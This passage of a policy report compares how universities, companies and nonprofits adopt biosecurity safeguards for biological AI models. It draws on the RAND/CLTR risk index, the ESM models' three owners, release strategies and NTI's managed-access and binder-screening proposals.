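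Joint work is common enough for this to matter. Of the 865 models with organization data, 249 (about 29%) involve organizations from more than one country, so each has at least two organizations to classify. Counting partnerships within a single country would raise that share.

The largest gap in the data may be the models that biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use and never describe in a paper. If 200 such models, none with a documented safeguard, were added to the 174 company models in the invented example, the share of company models with a documented safeguard would fall from 2.9% to 1.3%, almost the same as everyone else's.

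Whether those in-house models belong in the count is debatable. Outsiders cannot use them, so their developers have less need to screen requests or check who is asking. But an employee could still misuse one. Teran, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that limited access may prevent some misuse but also make it harder to see what a model can do.

Some of the gaps probably make companies look worse than they are. A company that vets its customers may describe this only in its terms of service, and the extraction instructions had no category for customer vetting anyway. One of Teran's interviewees saw a growing number of companies offering biological design through websites and APIs, which suggests that this gap is getting larger.

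The count could therefore overstate or understate how often companies adopt safeguards. Leaving out in-house models may overstate adoption by excluding many non-adopters, while leaving out customer checks may understate it by missing some adopters. No statistical adjustment can determine the direction of the overall bias without data on how many adopters and non-adopters are missing.

Hanke and colleagues, like Rivera, see a lack of resources as a barrier to safeguards at universities. The published rates do not test this, because they do not compare adoption at richer and poorer laboratories.

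### The RAND and CLTR risk index

A low rate of safeguard adoption is alarming only if the models could do serious harm. Aharony (2026) points out in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* that a catalogue can record whether a developer reports safeguards without showing what the model enables people to do. Model size doesn't reliably indicate capability either, because larger biological models do not consistently outperform smaller ones.

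In September 2025, RAND, a policy research organization, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, an attempt to supply that missing information. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the researchers found 1,131 tools: 890 through a literature search, 196 through expert suggestions and 45 through targeted searches. They narrowed these to 367 with potentially advanced capabilities and then to 57 for detailed assessment.

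RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scored the 57 tools on their capabilities for misuse, their maturity and their availability. It rated 13 as Red, meaning high concern, and 15 as Amber, meaning that each needs a follow-up assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools have capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

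Models in the index differ greatly in how much they need a safeguard, which matters when judging their developers. About half of the 57 tools needed no immediate action, even though the researchers had chosen all 57 from the most advanced. Hanke and colleagues conclude that most biological models developed so far pose no substantial risk.

The index does report openness. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), 47 of the 57 tools (82.5%) had at least one open-source component, and 8 of the tools in the highest category of concern (61.5%) were fully open. The first figure includes partly open tools and the second does not, so comparing them doesn't show that dangerous tools are less open than the others.

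Availability is part of the score, so an open tool can end up in the Red group partly because it is open. The finding that 8 of the 13 are fully open is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. Chan and colleagues' finding of no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and its accessibility is more telling. If developers were systematically restricting their most dangerous tools, more capable tools should have been less accessible. But with only 57 tools, a modest tendency could have gone undetected.

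Zakaria's presentation breaks the tools down by country and category, and RAND's summary gives the risk ratings, but neither compares universities with companies. Outsiders cannot easily add sector labels because the index does not name the tools it assessed, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. They interpret the omission as a deliberate choice to avoid giving malicious users a list of tools to look for.

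RAND is building an observatory to update the assessments continuously. It plans to identify the tools, sectors and geographic clusters that need closer scrutiny, but does not specify whether "sectors" will separate universities from companies or one industry from another. RAND will publish summaries on a public website and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted government users, so a government funder might be able to learn how universities and companies compare even if a journal editor cannot.

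### Getting a better comparison

No public source appears to give safeguard rates by sector for biological models alone. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025), compiled from roughly 10 to 20 examples, is the closest to a list of individual developers. It records each tool's organization, forms of access and biosecurity actions, but not the organization's sector.

A reader could add each developer's sector in an hour, but the result would not be an adoption rate. The compilers searched for public statements and practices on biosecurity, so they were unlikely to include developers who had published nothing. Their list of biosecurity actions also covers more than safeguards. For AlphaFold 3, the listed actions are a statement acknowledging risk, expert advice, evaluations and community consultations, none of which limits what the model can produce or who can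 use it. The repository has a separate note that users must authenticate themselves on a secure server.

A researcher could make a better comparison by requesting the redacted fields in Epoch AI's database. There are only about 17 adopters, so the researcher could classify every one by hand, recording legal form, employers, funding, computing power and distributors. Classifying a random sample of 200 of the remaining models would show roughly what share each sector makes. If companies made 15% of the sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The small number of adopters would still be the main source of uncertainty.

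Manlangit and colleagues did something similar for countries. They started with 361 protein engineering models from Epoch AI's data and assigned 103 of them to a country by hand, using the corresponding author's affiliation. This method is quick and easy to repeat, but it would work poorly for sectors because it would label a whole team by one person's employer.

Searching a single category can miss important models. ESM3 is a protein model, but the database lists it as general-purpose, so a search of the protein engineering category misses a known adopter. ProteinMPNN was absent from the database, as expected for a 2022 tool, because the database starts in September 2024. With so few adopters, researchers should search every category before calculating rates.

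The comparison should also match models by what they can do, so that it compares developers whose models raise similar concerns. A company's virus-design model and a university's tool for predicting whether two proteins bind need different safeguards, so a difference between them is weak evidence that sector matters. Matching might leave only one or two adopters in some groups, and the researcher would then learn more by reading what those developers did than by calculating a percentage.

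## One research team under three owners

When two developers handle risk differently, it is hard to tell whether the cause is their legal form or their people. The ESM models, a series of AI models trained on protein sequences, offer a partial test because much of one research team worked on them under three owners: Meta, a venture-funded startup called EvolutionaryScale, and a nonprofit called Biohub. If companies are more willing than other developers to adopt safeguards, the team should have adopted more of them under the two companies than under the nonprofit.

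The team grew and changed, but a core stayed together. Zeming Lin, first author of the ESM-2 paper, and Alex Rives, first author of the paper on its predecessor, also co-wrote the ESM3 and ESMC papers. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the code repository for its newest models, lists 25 authors for the ESM3 paper, 15 of whom also worked on the ESMC paper along with 26 other people.

The basic method also carried over. During training, the software hides some of a protein's amino acids, and the model learns to guess them from the rest. To guess well, it has to learn patterns left by evolution, which reflect the protein's shape and function. Scientists can use the model's internal representation to predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation.

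### ESM-2 at Meta

Meta released ESM-2 in 2022 in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, according to *Endowing Protein Language Models with Structural Knowledge* (2024). Meta put the code and weights on GitHub, so anyone with suitable hardware could run even the largest version. It also hosted ESMFold, a companion model that predicts protein structures from ESM-2's representations, and let scientists use it through an API. *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* used that API to compare ESMFold with other structure-prediction programs.

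ESM-2 has no known safeguard. Curtis and colleagues included ESM3 in their 2024 list of developers' efforts against misuse, but not ESM-2. They evidently knew the team's work, so the omission is fairly good evidence that Meta had published no such efforts for ESM-2. Meta could still have held an internal review that it never described.

The training data probably included viruses. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) describes viral sequences as present but strongly underrepresented in the ESM models other than the open version of ESM3. Knowledge of viruses has legitimate uses. *ESM Cambrian*, Biohub's post about ESMC, mentions a COVID-19 early warning system among the applications of ESM-2 and its predecessors. Removing viruses from the training data might have made such work harder.

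Meta closed its protein team in 2023, a year of mass layoffs. The model weights remained available after the people who understood them best had left.

### ESM3 at EvolutionaryScale

Rives and several former colleagues founded EvolutionaryScale, which became a public benefit corporation. In June 2024 the startup introduced ESM3 and announced a $142 million seed round. Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and the investment firm Lux Capital led the round, and Amazon and NVIDIA's venture arm also took part. The company therefore had a stated public purpose, but also investors who expected its models to earn money.

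EvolutionaryScale offered small, medium and large ESM3 models through an API, the largest with 98 billion parameters. It published the weights and code only for ESM3-open, a small version with 1.4 billion parameters.

The ESM3 paper, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025), describes two safeguards for the open version. The team removed viral proteins from the training data, and proteins related to dangerous pathogens and toxins on a US government list. It also removed keywords about viruses and toxins so users could not prompt the model with them. The filtering weakened the model's predictions about viruses, as Rivera noted.

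*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* reports that, despite the filter, a simple linear classifier can separate viral proteins from cellular ones using ESM3-open's representations. This does not show that the filter failed, because recognising that a protein is unusual is much easier than designing a dangerous one. Representations of this kind might even improve biosecurity by helping screening software catch viral proteins that ordinary sequence comparison misses.

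Keeping the larger models on an API is less clearly a safeguard. EvolutionaryScale wrote that it built and deployed all its models under a framework for responsible development, but a startup that sells access also has a commercial reason to keep its best weights private. The filter is a clearer case because it made the free model worse at some legitimate tasks. The paper gives misuse as the reason for the filter, which is enough under the definition used here, even though the filter may also have given vaccine developers a reason to pay for a hosted version.

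The licence for ESM3-open is not evidence of a safeguard either way. EvolutionaryScale now describes it on its website as an MIT licence, which allows commercial use, while skills.sh's *ESM Protein Language Models* (2026) describes the open weights as non-commercial. A ban on commercial use protects a company's income but does little to stop someone who intends harm.

### ESMC and ESMFold2 at Biohub

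In November 2025, Biohub (2025) announced that EvolutionaryScale's team would join it and that Rives would become its head of science. Latent Space's *ESM*, the notes to a podcast interview with Rives, calls the move an acquisition. Biohub also took over the startup's hosted service and later wrote to its registered users about the new models. Rives kept his affiliations with MIT and the Broad Institute, so he is as hard to classify as Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute.

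Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of the first owner, Meta, founded the third, Biohub, with Priscilla Chan, and Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) describes the couple as its funders. The three owners are therefore less independent of one another than their legal forms suggest.

On May 27, 2026, Biohub (2026) released ESMC, a protein language model; ESMFold2, which predicts structures from ESMC's representations; and an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins. It published the weights of both models, including the 6-billion-parameter version of ESMC, under an MIT licence.

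Before the release, Biohub's safety team assessed each component separately, including a system for designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. The team considered accidents as well as deliberate misuse, and compared the new tools with similar ones that were already open. The comparison is sensible because a model adds little risk if people can already download an equally capable one. But if every developer reasons this way, openly available capabilities can keep rising in small steps without anyone assessing the total increase.

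Biohub also ran capability evaluations to test how much its models could help with specific tasks that matter for misuse, and put the details in an appendix to the ESMC paper. Its repository and its model card, Biohub's *ESMC*, mention the evaluations but don't list the tasks or scores, so a funder would need the appendix to judge whether the results support open release.

Readers can also check the appendix for any exclusion of viral data. Biohub names three sources of training sequences on the model card and does not mention leaving out viruses. One source, UniRef, normally includes viral proteins, so some may well have remained. But Biohub could have filtered them out without mentioning it on the card.

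Biohub says the risk assessments informed its decision to publish the weights, but it had already promised in November 2025 to share its models and datasets freely. That promise does not prove the assessments were a formality, since the safety team may have found no serious risk. Still, anyone relying on the assessments would want to know what result would have led Biohub to withhold a model, and whether it has ever withheld one.

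Biohub's free hosted platform restricts keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins. Researchers with a legitimate need can apply through Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, and the review may take up to 30 days. This screening and managed access clearly meet the definition of a safeguard. But the same researchers could download ESMC and run it on their own machines without waiting, because the screening does not come with the weights. The screening therefore mainly affects people who lack the hardware or skill to run the model themselves.

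Biohub's acceptable use policy has a similar limit. It forbids people from using Biohub's services to reconstruct sequences of concern, conduct weapons research or get around its filters, and Biohub can suspend users who do. Biohub also asks people who download the models to follow the policy. But an MIT licence lets them use and modify the software for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice, so for downloaded copies the policy is probably closer to a request than a binding condition.

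### What changed with each owner

The last row of the table shows what stayed the same.

| | Meta | EvolutionaryScale | Biohub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Large technology company | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit |
| Published weights | All sizes of ESM-2 | Smallest version of ESM3 | All sizes of ESMC, and ESMFold2 |
| Data exclusion | None known | Viruses and listed toxins, in ESM3-open | Unknown |
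| Risk assessment | None known | General framework for responsible development | Separate assessment of each component |
| Capability evaluation | None known | Prediction of viral fitness | Tasks that matter for misuse |
| Screening of hosted requests | None known | Unknown | Keywords and sequences |
| Core of the team | Rives, Lin and others | Rives, Lin and others | Rives, Lin and others |

The pattern does not match the rule of thumb. The two companies behaved very differently, and Biohub documented more risk assessment than either. The team's habits did not determine the outcome either, since many of the same people published everything under one owner and held back their largest models under the next.

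A survey would count both EvolutionaryScale and Biohub as adopters, but the startup limited what its downloadable model could do, while Biohub limited what people could do on its website and published the strongest version of ESMC for anyone to download. A funder worried about people altering a model on their own computers would value the startup's filter more, while one worried about casual misuse by people with little technical skill might prefer Biohub's screening.

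ESMC provides the closest comparison between two owners. EvolutionaryScale, a company, introduced this family of models in December 2024 but did not publish the weights of the largest version. Biohub, a nonprofit, later published them, and Phylo (2026), a company that offers the model in its own software, described it as "fully open for the first time". Many of the same scientists were involved in both decisions.

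That looks like an effect of ownership, but the roughly 18 months that had passed could also explain it. By then the model was no longer new, and other open tools had improved. A safety team that compares a model with existing open tools could reasonably approve in 2026 what it would have held back in 2024. EvolutionaryScale might eventually have published the weights too, once newer models had made them less valuable.

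### Why three periods cannot isolate ownership

Each owner had the team during a different period, so anything else that changed between those periods could explain the results just as well. For example, concern about misuse may have grown. Meta released ESM-2 about two years before the commitments on responsible protein design and the *Science* article by Bloomfield and colleagues. A developer that published a model in 2022 without discussing biosecurity was following normal practice. Meta might have acted differently in 2026, and a nonprofit that released ESM-2 in 2022 might have said no more about misuse than Meta did.

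However, Boltz opened its API a month after Biohub's release, and its terms had no biosecurity clause. This suggests that rising concern over time did not by itself produce Biohub's safeguards, but the evidence is weak because the two developers' models differ.

A US executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require safety information from companies that trained biological models with more than 10²³ computing operations. EvolutionaryScale used about ten times that amount for its largest version of ESM3, so it had a legal reason to consider documenting risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biohub later documented its assessments more fully than EvolutionaryScale had, so the requirement cannot explain the difference.

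The models differ too. Biohub describes ESM3 as a model for generating proteins and ESMC as a model for representing them. A developer of any legal form might reasonably restrict a generator more tightly. That could explain why EvolutionaryScale filtered ESM3-open and why Biohub saw less need to hold back ESMC.

But the distinction is weaker than it sounds, because scientists can also use Biohub's release to design proteins. They run ESMFold2 in reverse, starting with a target and searching for a sequence that the model predicts will bind it. Biohub tested such designs against five targets that matter in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the small binders worked, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of the designs based on antibodies. The release therefore included a capable design tool, although these medical results don't show that anyone could design a weapon with it.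 A difference in model type is not enough to explain why Biohub was more open.

The team also gained expertise in biosecurity. Jassi Pannu, who studies biosecurity at Johns Hopkins University, is an author of the ESMC paper but not of the ESM3 paper. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Pannu discusses a proposal to restrict the small share of biological data (about 1%, according to the host) that links pathogens' sequences to dangerous properties, while keeping the rest open. Someone who favors this proposal could support publishing most models' weights and still want strict control of certain data. The author list does not show what Pannu did on the project, or whether she supported the decision to publish.

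Pannu also worked on Evo 2, and Hsu co-wrote both the Evo 2 and ESM3 papers. Ideas about safeguards, such as leaving viruses out of the training data, may therefore spread through shared colleagues, even between organizations with different legal forms. If so, Evo 2 and ESM3 are not two independent examples of developers deciding to filter their data, and it may be more informative to ask who worked on a model than who owned it.

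Funding is another possible explanation. EvolutionaryScale needed income from its models, while Biohub has philanthropic support and plans to expand its computing capacity tenfold by 2028. Biohub can afford to give away weights, run a free platform and pay a safety team. A small nonprofit without wealthy donors might be able to give away weights but not do the other two.

New owners revise old pages, so the written record can mislead. Biohub's post on ESMC still calls ESM3 "our flagship", wording that fits the startup better than the nonprofit. But the post also describes Biohub's safety team and has a revision date of September 2, 2026. A reader who took it for the startup's original announcement would credit EvolutionaryScale with a safety process that belongs to Biohub. Anyone comparing owners should check the date of each safety statement and look for an archived copy.

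Three owners are too few to separate these explanations, but they are enough to show that companies do not always document more safeguards than nonprofits and that a team can change its release policy when it moves. A funder or journal should therefore reassess a developer after a change of owner, even if the scientists are the same. The new owner may have added screening or a safety team, but it may also have published weights that the old owner kept private.

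Biohub's next large generative model could provide better evidence on whether ownership or the kind of model matters more. It would come from the same owner and probably many of the same people, but would be closer in type to ESM3 than ESMC is. If Biohub filters the training data or keeps the weights private, the kind of model will look more important than ownership. If it publishes the largest version in full, trained on unfiltered data, its commitment to open science will look like the better explanation.

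## Judging by how the model is released

EvolutionaryScale filtered the training data of the model it published, while Biohub screens requests only on its hosted platform. In both cases, the release strategy strongly influenced which safeguards the developer could use. If the same is true elsewhere, a funder might learn more by asking how an applicant plans to release a model than whether the applicant is a university or a company.

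### What each form of release permits

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorts developers' safeguards into three levels. Filtering training data and training a model to refuse requests change the model itself, while monitoring and access control change how people use it. Evaluations before release form a third level because their results inform the other choices.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to do its safety work before release. It can leave hazardous sequences out of the training data, test the finished model, and cancel the release if the results are alarming. After publication, it cannot see how people use the model or recall the copies. People who have the weights can also partly undo the safeguards built into them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

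Withholding the weights doesn't always keep a model private. Carter and Butchello distinguish between a model's code, training data and weights. The code contains the architecture and algorithms, and may be all that a journal's reviewers need to judge the work. If the developer publishes both the code and the training data, a competent person with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. Withholding only the weights therefore restricts access when training is very expensive, as it was for Evo 2, but does little when anyone can train the model on one machine over a weekend.

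With hosted access, the developer can check who a user is, screen the input and output of every request, and keep a log. It can also suspend a user or take the model offline. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that monitoring the number or pattern of a user's queries would be enough to reveal unusual activity. Hosting can also widen access, because users don't need powerful hardware or the skill to install the software.

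The developer of an unreleased model has no outside users to check, but outside scientists cannot examine the model. A group at one US national laboratory told Carter and Butchello about its model that simulates epidemics in the United States (not a biological model in the sense used here). The government sponsor told the group to restrict access. The group runs scenarios that federal agencies request, and staff explain the results in briefings. It has few options for publishing its results because most journals want open access to the model.

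| Measure | Published weights | Hosted access | Unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and capability evaluation | Before release | Before release and during use | Internally |
| Screening of requests and outputs | Users can remove it | Yes | Staff only |
| Identity checks | Before download, if at all | Yes | Staff only |
| Logging | No | Yes | Staff only |
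| Withdrawal | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Outside scrutiny | Extensive | Limited to what users can query | Almost none |

Restrictions may also become less effective over time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier LLM developers, warns that frontier AI systems may be increasingly able to approximate parts of a restricted tool using public papers and software.

A developer can release the same model in several ways. Google DeepMind, for example, lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3 but gives the weights only to noncommercial users. A reader assessing a model should start with the most open version, because a user who wants to avoid the host's checks will look for that one.

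### Epoch AI's breakdown by kind of safeguard

Epoch AI found that frontier LLMs and biological models have different kinds of safeguards. Among frontier LLMs with safeguards, 95% filter requests or outputs, and 62% restrict access. Among the other models with safeguards, most of them biological models, only 6% use such filters. 65% of them use post-training measures, which developers add after the main training run, and 35% exclude data from training. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one model can have several safeguards.

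Those figures correspond to about 20 and 13 of the 21 frontier LLMs with safeguards. Among the other 17 models, they correspond to 1 with filtering, 11 with post-training measures and 6 with data exclusion.

Release strategy plausibly explains the difference, because a developer can filter requests only if it runs the model for other people. Companies usually host their frontier LLMs, but only 3.8% of the biological models in the whole database, or about 45, are available through an API alone. Inference code, which is the code for running the model, is open for 58% of models, and 23% have open weights.

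The real share of models with open weights is probably higher than 23%, because Epoch AI instructed the extraction software to record open weights only when a paper explicitly mentioned them. If a paper linked to a code repository without saying that it also contained the weights, the software should have recorded only the code.

The gap in filtering may also be smaller than it looks, because some filters may have been labelled as post-training measures. Under the same instructions, "post-training safety techniques" included screening users' inputs and blocking hazardous outputs, both forms of filtering. Staff then checked every reported safeguard by hand and may have reclassified some. In the extreme case where all 11 post-training measures were really filters, as many as 12 of the 17 models (71%) would use filtering, much closer to the rate for frontier LLMs.

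Even a willing host would find it harder to filter proteins than text. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) describes comparing proteins with databases of known viral sequences as a simple check that works at large scale. But a newly designed protein may resemble nothing in those databases, so the host would need to predict what it does. The paper tests leading protein-interaction predictors on 13 well-understood pairs of viral proteins and human receptors, and warns that such tools are often too inaccurate for biosecurity.

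Epoch AI's breakdown therefore fits the idea that release strategy affects the kind of safeguard, but cannot prove it, because the two groups also differ in model type, developer size and the technical difficulty of filtering. A better test would compare safeguard rates for hosted and published biological models. Epoch AI has not published those rates, but a researcher with access to the redacted safeguard data could calculate them.

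### The circularity objection

Using release strategy to predict safeguards risks circular reasoning. If restricting access counts as a safeguard, every developer that restricts access to prevent misuse is an adopter by definition. Release strategy would then appear to predict adoption even if these developers did nothing else about misuse.

The definition used here avoids part of the problem because it excludes hosting a model for purely commercial reasons. But it includes managed access, so a useful check is to see what happens when managed access is left out.

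Very little changes in Epoch AI's data. At least 20 of the 22 frontier LLMs (91%) would still have a safeguard, because 20 use filtering. Among the other 1,174 models, between 11 and 17 (0.9% to 1.4%) would still have one. The exact number is uncertain because some of the 17 may have only an access restriction.

Leaving access restrictions out of the comparison still does not fully answer the objection, because filtering also requires a host to enforce it reliably. A fairer comparison would use measures available to every developer, such as risk assessments and capability evaluations. Both are far more common for frontier LLMs than for the other models, so hosting alone cannot explain the gap.

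For biological models, the only evidence is individual cases. Evo 2 shows that a developer can publish weights and still adopt a safeguard, and Boltz's API terms suggest that hosting a model does not guarantee that it will have safeguards.

Counting only the measures available to everyone can also be unfair to hosts. A host that screens every request has less need to exclude data, because it can block dangerous uses while letting vaccine researchers use the model for work on viruses. EvolutionaryScale's release of ESM3 is consistent with this, because the company described its data filter as a protection for the open version. A survey that counted only data exclusion would make a host with excellent screening look worse than a laboratory that filtered its data but could no longer monitor how its model was used.

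Reviewers should therefore judge each developer against the options it had. When a developer plans to publish weights, they should ask what it excluded from the training data, what it tested, and what result would have stopped the release. If the developer plans to host the model, they should also ask who can open an account, what the host screens, and how long it keeps logs.

### When concern about misuse comes first

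Even if hosted models have more safeguards, hosting may not be the cause. A developer that fears misuse may host its model for that reason, and would have looked for other safeguards anyway.

Carter and Butchello describe a small international organization that followed this order. It had built a tool for testing whether AI-designed sequences could get past the screening used by DNA synthesis companies. The organization judged the tool and some of the accompanying data risky, then began planning tiers of access. Another organization in their case studies, which funds and develops biological models, had fully released some smaller ones and was considering hosting, among other options, for any that posed significant risks.

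Other restrictions have little to do with misuse. A small foundation that shares biological datasets requires a password and an access key, mainly so that the scientists who contributed the data can publish first. The foundation also cares about biosecurity and removes sequences that match known pathogens or toxins, but the password is poor evidence of that concern.

Confidence in a safeguard can also lead a developer to release a model's weights. AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited data filtering as a justification for doing so.

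But fear of misuse probably does not drive most release decisions, because the RAND and CLTR risk index showed no link between a tool's capabilities for misuse and how accessible it is.

Someone who only wants to predict a developer's behaviour can use release strategy as a clue without knowing whether it causes that behaviour. A funder who wants to change the behaviour does need to know. Suppose that ten developers host their models. Six do so because they fear misuse, and all six screen requests. The other four host to earn money, and one of them screens. Seven of the ten therefore screen, so hosting looks like a good predictor of screening. But if a funder paid ten laboratories that were indifferent to misuse to host their models, it should expect only two or three to screen, because only one in four of the commercial hosts does. To get more of them to screen, the funder would have to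 ask for screening as well as hosting.

### NTI's framework for managed access

Developers who want to restrict a model have had little guidance on how much restriction it needs. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), Carter and Wheeler proposed several pilot projects for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), including a written framework for managed access and a system for screening requests. NTI has since published early versions of both.

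Carter and Butchello's January 2026 framework draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and a workshop. It matches the checks on users to the model's risk level and how much of the model they receive.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the code, data and weights | Who may use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that scores whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
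| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of one common gene-therapy virus | Identified users who also have a reason for access | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identified users with a specific project that needs the model | Identified users who also have a reason for access |

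From level 2 upwards, API access to a model requires the same checks as access to a full model one level below. Carter and Butchello allow this because a host can keep watching how people use the model. They would move a model to a higher level if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism.

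In the lightest check, the developer confirms the applicant's email address or phone number and institutional affiliation. Scientists already accept something similar from GISAID, a database of virus sequences that requires an institutional email address. At the next level, the developer might speak to the applicant by video or check government identification, and look for publications or other links to science. In the strictest check, it would also review project plans or grant documents, or contact a colleague who knows about the project.

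Most developers could manage the lightest check, which is to require users to register and accept a licence before downloading a model. Hugging Face, where many laboratories already post weights, can do this, so a laboratory would not have to build its own system. Applying the rules consistently for years is harder, especially where staff turnover is high.

The stricter checks take a lot of staff time when a model has many users. People have downloaded Evo 2 from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times. If those downloads came from 10,000 people and each check took 15 minutes, the checks would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A rich nonprofit or a large company could pay for that, but a university laboratory probably could not.

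Shared platforms could spread the cost. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has committed to one for its own tools. National laboratories have the staff and computers to run another, but one of Carter and Butchello's interviewees doubted that a US platform would work for resources meant for users worldwide. Checks on affiliation tend to favour people at established, wealthy institutions. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, rather than software, to decide.

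Evo 2 and ESMC resemble the example for level 2. If they belong there, the framework would let anyone use them through an API but allow only identified users with a legitimate affiliation to download the full models. Arc and Biohub let anyone download the weights. Neither was necessarily careless, because the framework is voluntary, Arc released Evo 2 before the framework existed, and a developer could argue that excluding viruses lowers a model's risk. But the framework is stricter than current practice even for models classified as low risk under it.

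Developers must also decide which level applies, and many have no biosecurity expert to ask. RAND plans a calculator that might help. Developers would enter a model's characteristics and how they plan to release it, and get a risk estimate and suggested voluntary safeguards.

### NTI's screening method for protein binders

NTI's screening method covers the narrower problem of harmful binders, which might attach to a protein that the body needs. Yassif and colleagues therefore check the target before the model designs anything.

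The user enters the target's amino acid sequence. A protein language model converts the sequence into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects properties such as the protein's function. The screening software uses the embedding and a database of potentially harmful targets to determine whether to flag the request.

Checking the input is easier than checking the output because the target is usually a known protein, while the new binder may not resemble any protein in a database. Checking the input therefore avoids much of the difficulty of predicting what an unfamiliar protein will do.

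A developer in any sector that hosts a binder design tool could use this method. Biohub could add it to the screening on its platform. Boltz could apply it to BoltzProt-1, though it might first have to revise its promise to process customers' inputs only to produce outputs. A university laboratory with a public web server could use it too. The method would probably need little computing compared with designing the binders, but someone would have to review the flagged requests.

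Companies that host other developers' models could also screen requests. Tamarind Bio's *Introducing the Tamarind Protein Design Agent* states that the agent's instructions include safeguards covering the design of binders that could be misused. The announcement does not specify what the agent would refuse, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards work. But it shows that a company distributing design tools can take some responsibility for misuse.

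The method is much less useful to a developer that publishes its model's weights, because users could run the model without the screening software even if the developer included it. The method also does not cover tools for other tasks, such as generating genomes or predicting how a virus will behave.

Yassif and colleagues describe their version as very early, and both the method and the database need more work. False alarms may be a particular problem because drug developers often have good reasons to target the same proteins that toxins attack. Yassif and colleagues suggest combining the screening with programmes that give trusted users fuller access. CEPI is developing such a programme, and OpenAI and Anthropic already have them for GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science. A host could then let a verified cancer researcher continue with a flagged request while blocking the same request from an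 anonymous account.

Carter and Wheeler also propose that design software attach a signed record of how the user made the protein, which a DNA synthesis company could read when it receives the order. This might help after a design leaves the host's servers. People running published weights on their own machines could avoid creating the record, but a synthesis company could choose to look more closely at orders that lack one.

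## Judging by how the developer earns money

Developers often choose a release strategy with income in mind. A company that sells access to a model has to host it, and one that designs its own drugs has little reason to let outsiders use its model. A business model may also be easier to judge early, because a funder can usually find out how a company expects to earn money before the company has trained a model.

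The table groups developers by what they sell and lists the incentives each group might have. These incentives are hypotheses, and some developers fit more than one row. NVIDIA, for example, sells processors and hosts models.

| What the developer sells | Why it might adopt safeguards | Why it might not | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs it designs itself | A scandal could frighten off pharmaceutical partners | It has no outside users to screen and little reason to publish an assessment | Isomorphic Labs |
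| Access to its own model | Customers have accounts, and the company can suspend them | Customers want secrecy and may leave if checks delay their work | Boltz, Chai Discovery, Profluent |
| Hosting of other developers' models | One screening system can cover hundreds of models | Customers can run the same open models elsewhere | Tamarind Bio |
| Computing hardware | It can attach conditions to large training runs | More use means more sales | NVIDIA |
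| Nothing | It has no paying customers to lose | It has no sales to pay for screening | Arc Institute, Biohub |

A company that could be sued for damages has a reason to check its users, but it can also write a contract that passes the cost to them, as Boltz did.

### Telling safeguards from restrictions that protect revenue

Companies also restrict models to protect their income. To tell these restrictions apart from biosecurity safeguards, it helps to ask whether the rule names misuse, whether anyone checks the users, and whether the rule would still have a purpose if the developer let everyone use the model commercially. A filter that blocks toxin sequences would still have one, but a ban on commercial use would disappear.

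The open model licence of InstaDeep, an AI company, has several rules that protect revenue. Users may not use the models commercially without a separate agreement, resell access, or use the outputs to train similar commercial models.

A commercial motive doesn't rule out concern about misuse. Carter and Butchello report that companies often consider security and potential misuse when deciding who gets access. The three questions are therefore more useful for testing what a restriction does than for working out the developer's private motives.

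### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind launched AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 on a free web server. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), written by DeepMind staff, describes how the company assessed the risks. An internal responsibility team, the AlphaFold developers and outside experts identified possible harms and benefits and judged how likely each was. A council within DeepMind then reviewed their work. Over the life of the AlphaFold project, the company consulted more than 50 experts in fields such as DNA synthesis, virology and national security.

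The team also compared the model with what people could already use, including the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that includes viral protein structures. It concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase risk compared with other available structure prediction tools. This risk assessment is more detailed than Arc's announcement of Evo 2, but Griffin and colleagues report no test results, so readers cannot check the conclusion.

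DeepMind also planned to block a small number of viral protein sequences on the server at launch, as a trial of screening for more powerful future models. The company wanted to avoid blocking legitimate work and invited feedback. AlphaFold 3 counts as having a safeguard for as long as the block is in force. The repository of biosecurity statements compiled by Shiying. H and ptnhean does not list the block among AlphaFold 3's biosecurity actions, so even a catalogue of such measures can miss one that the developer has published.

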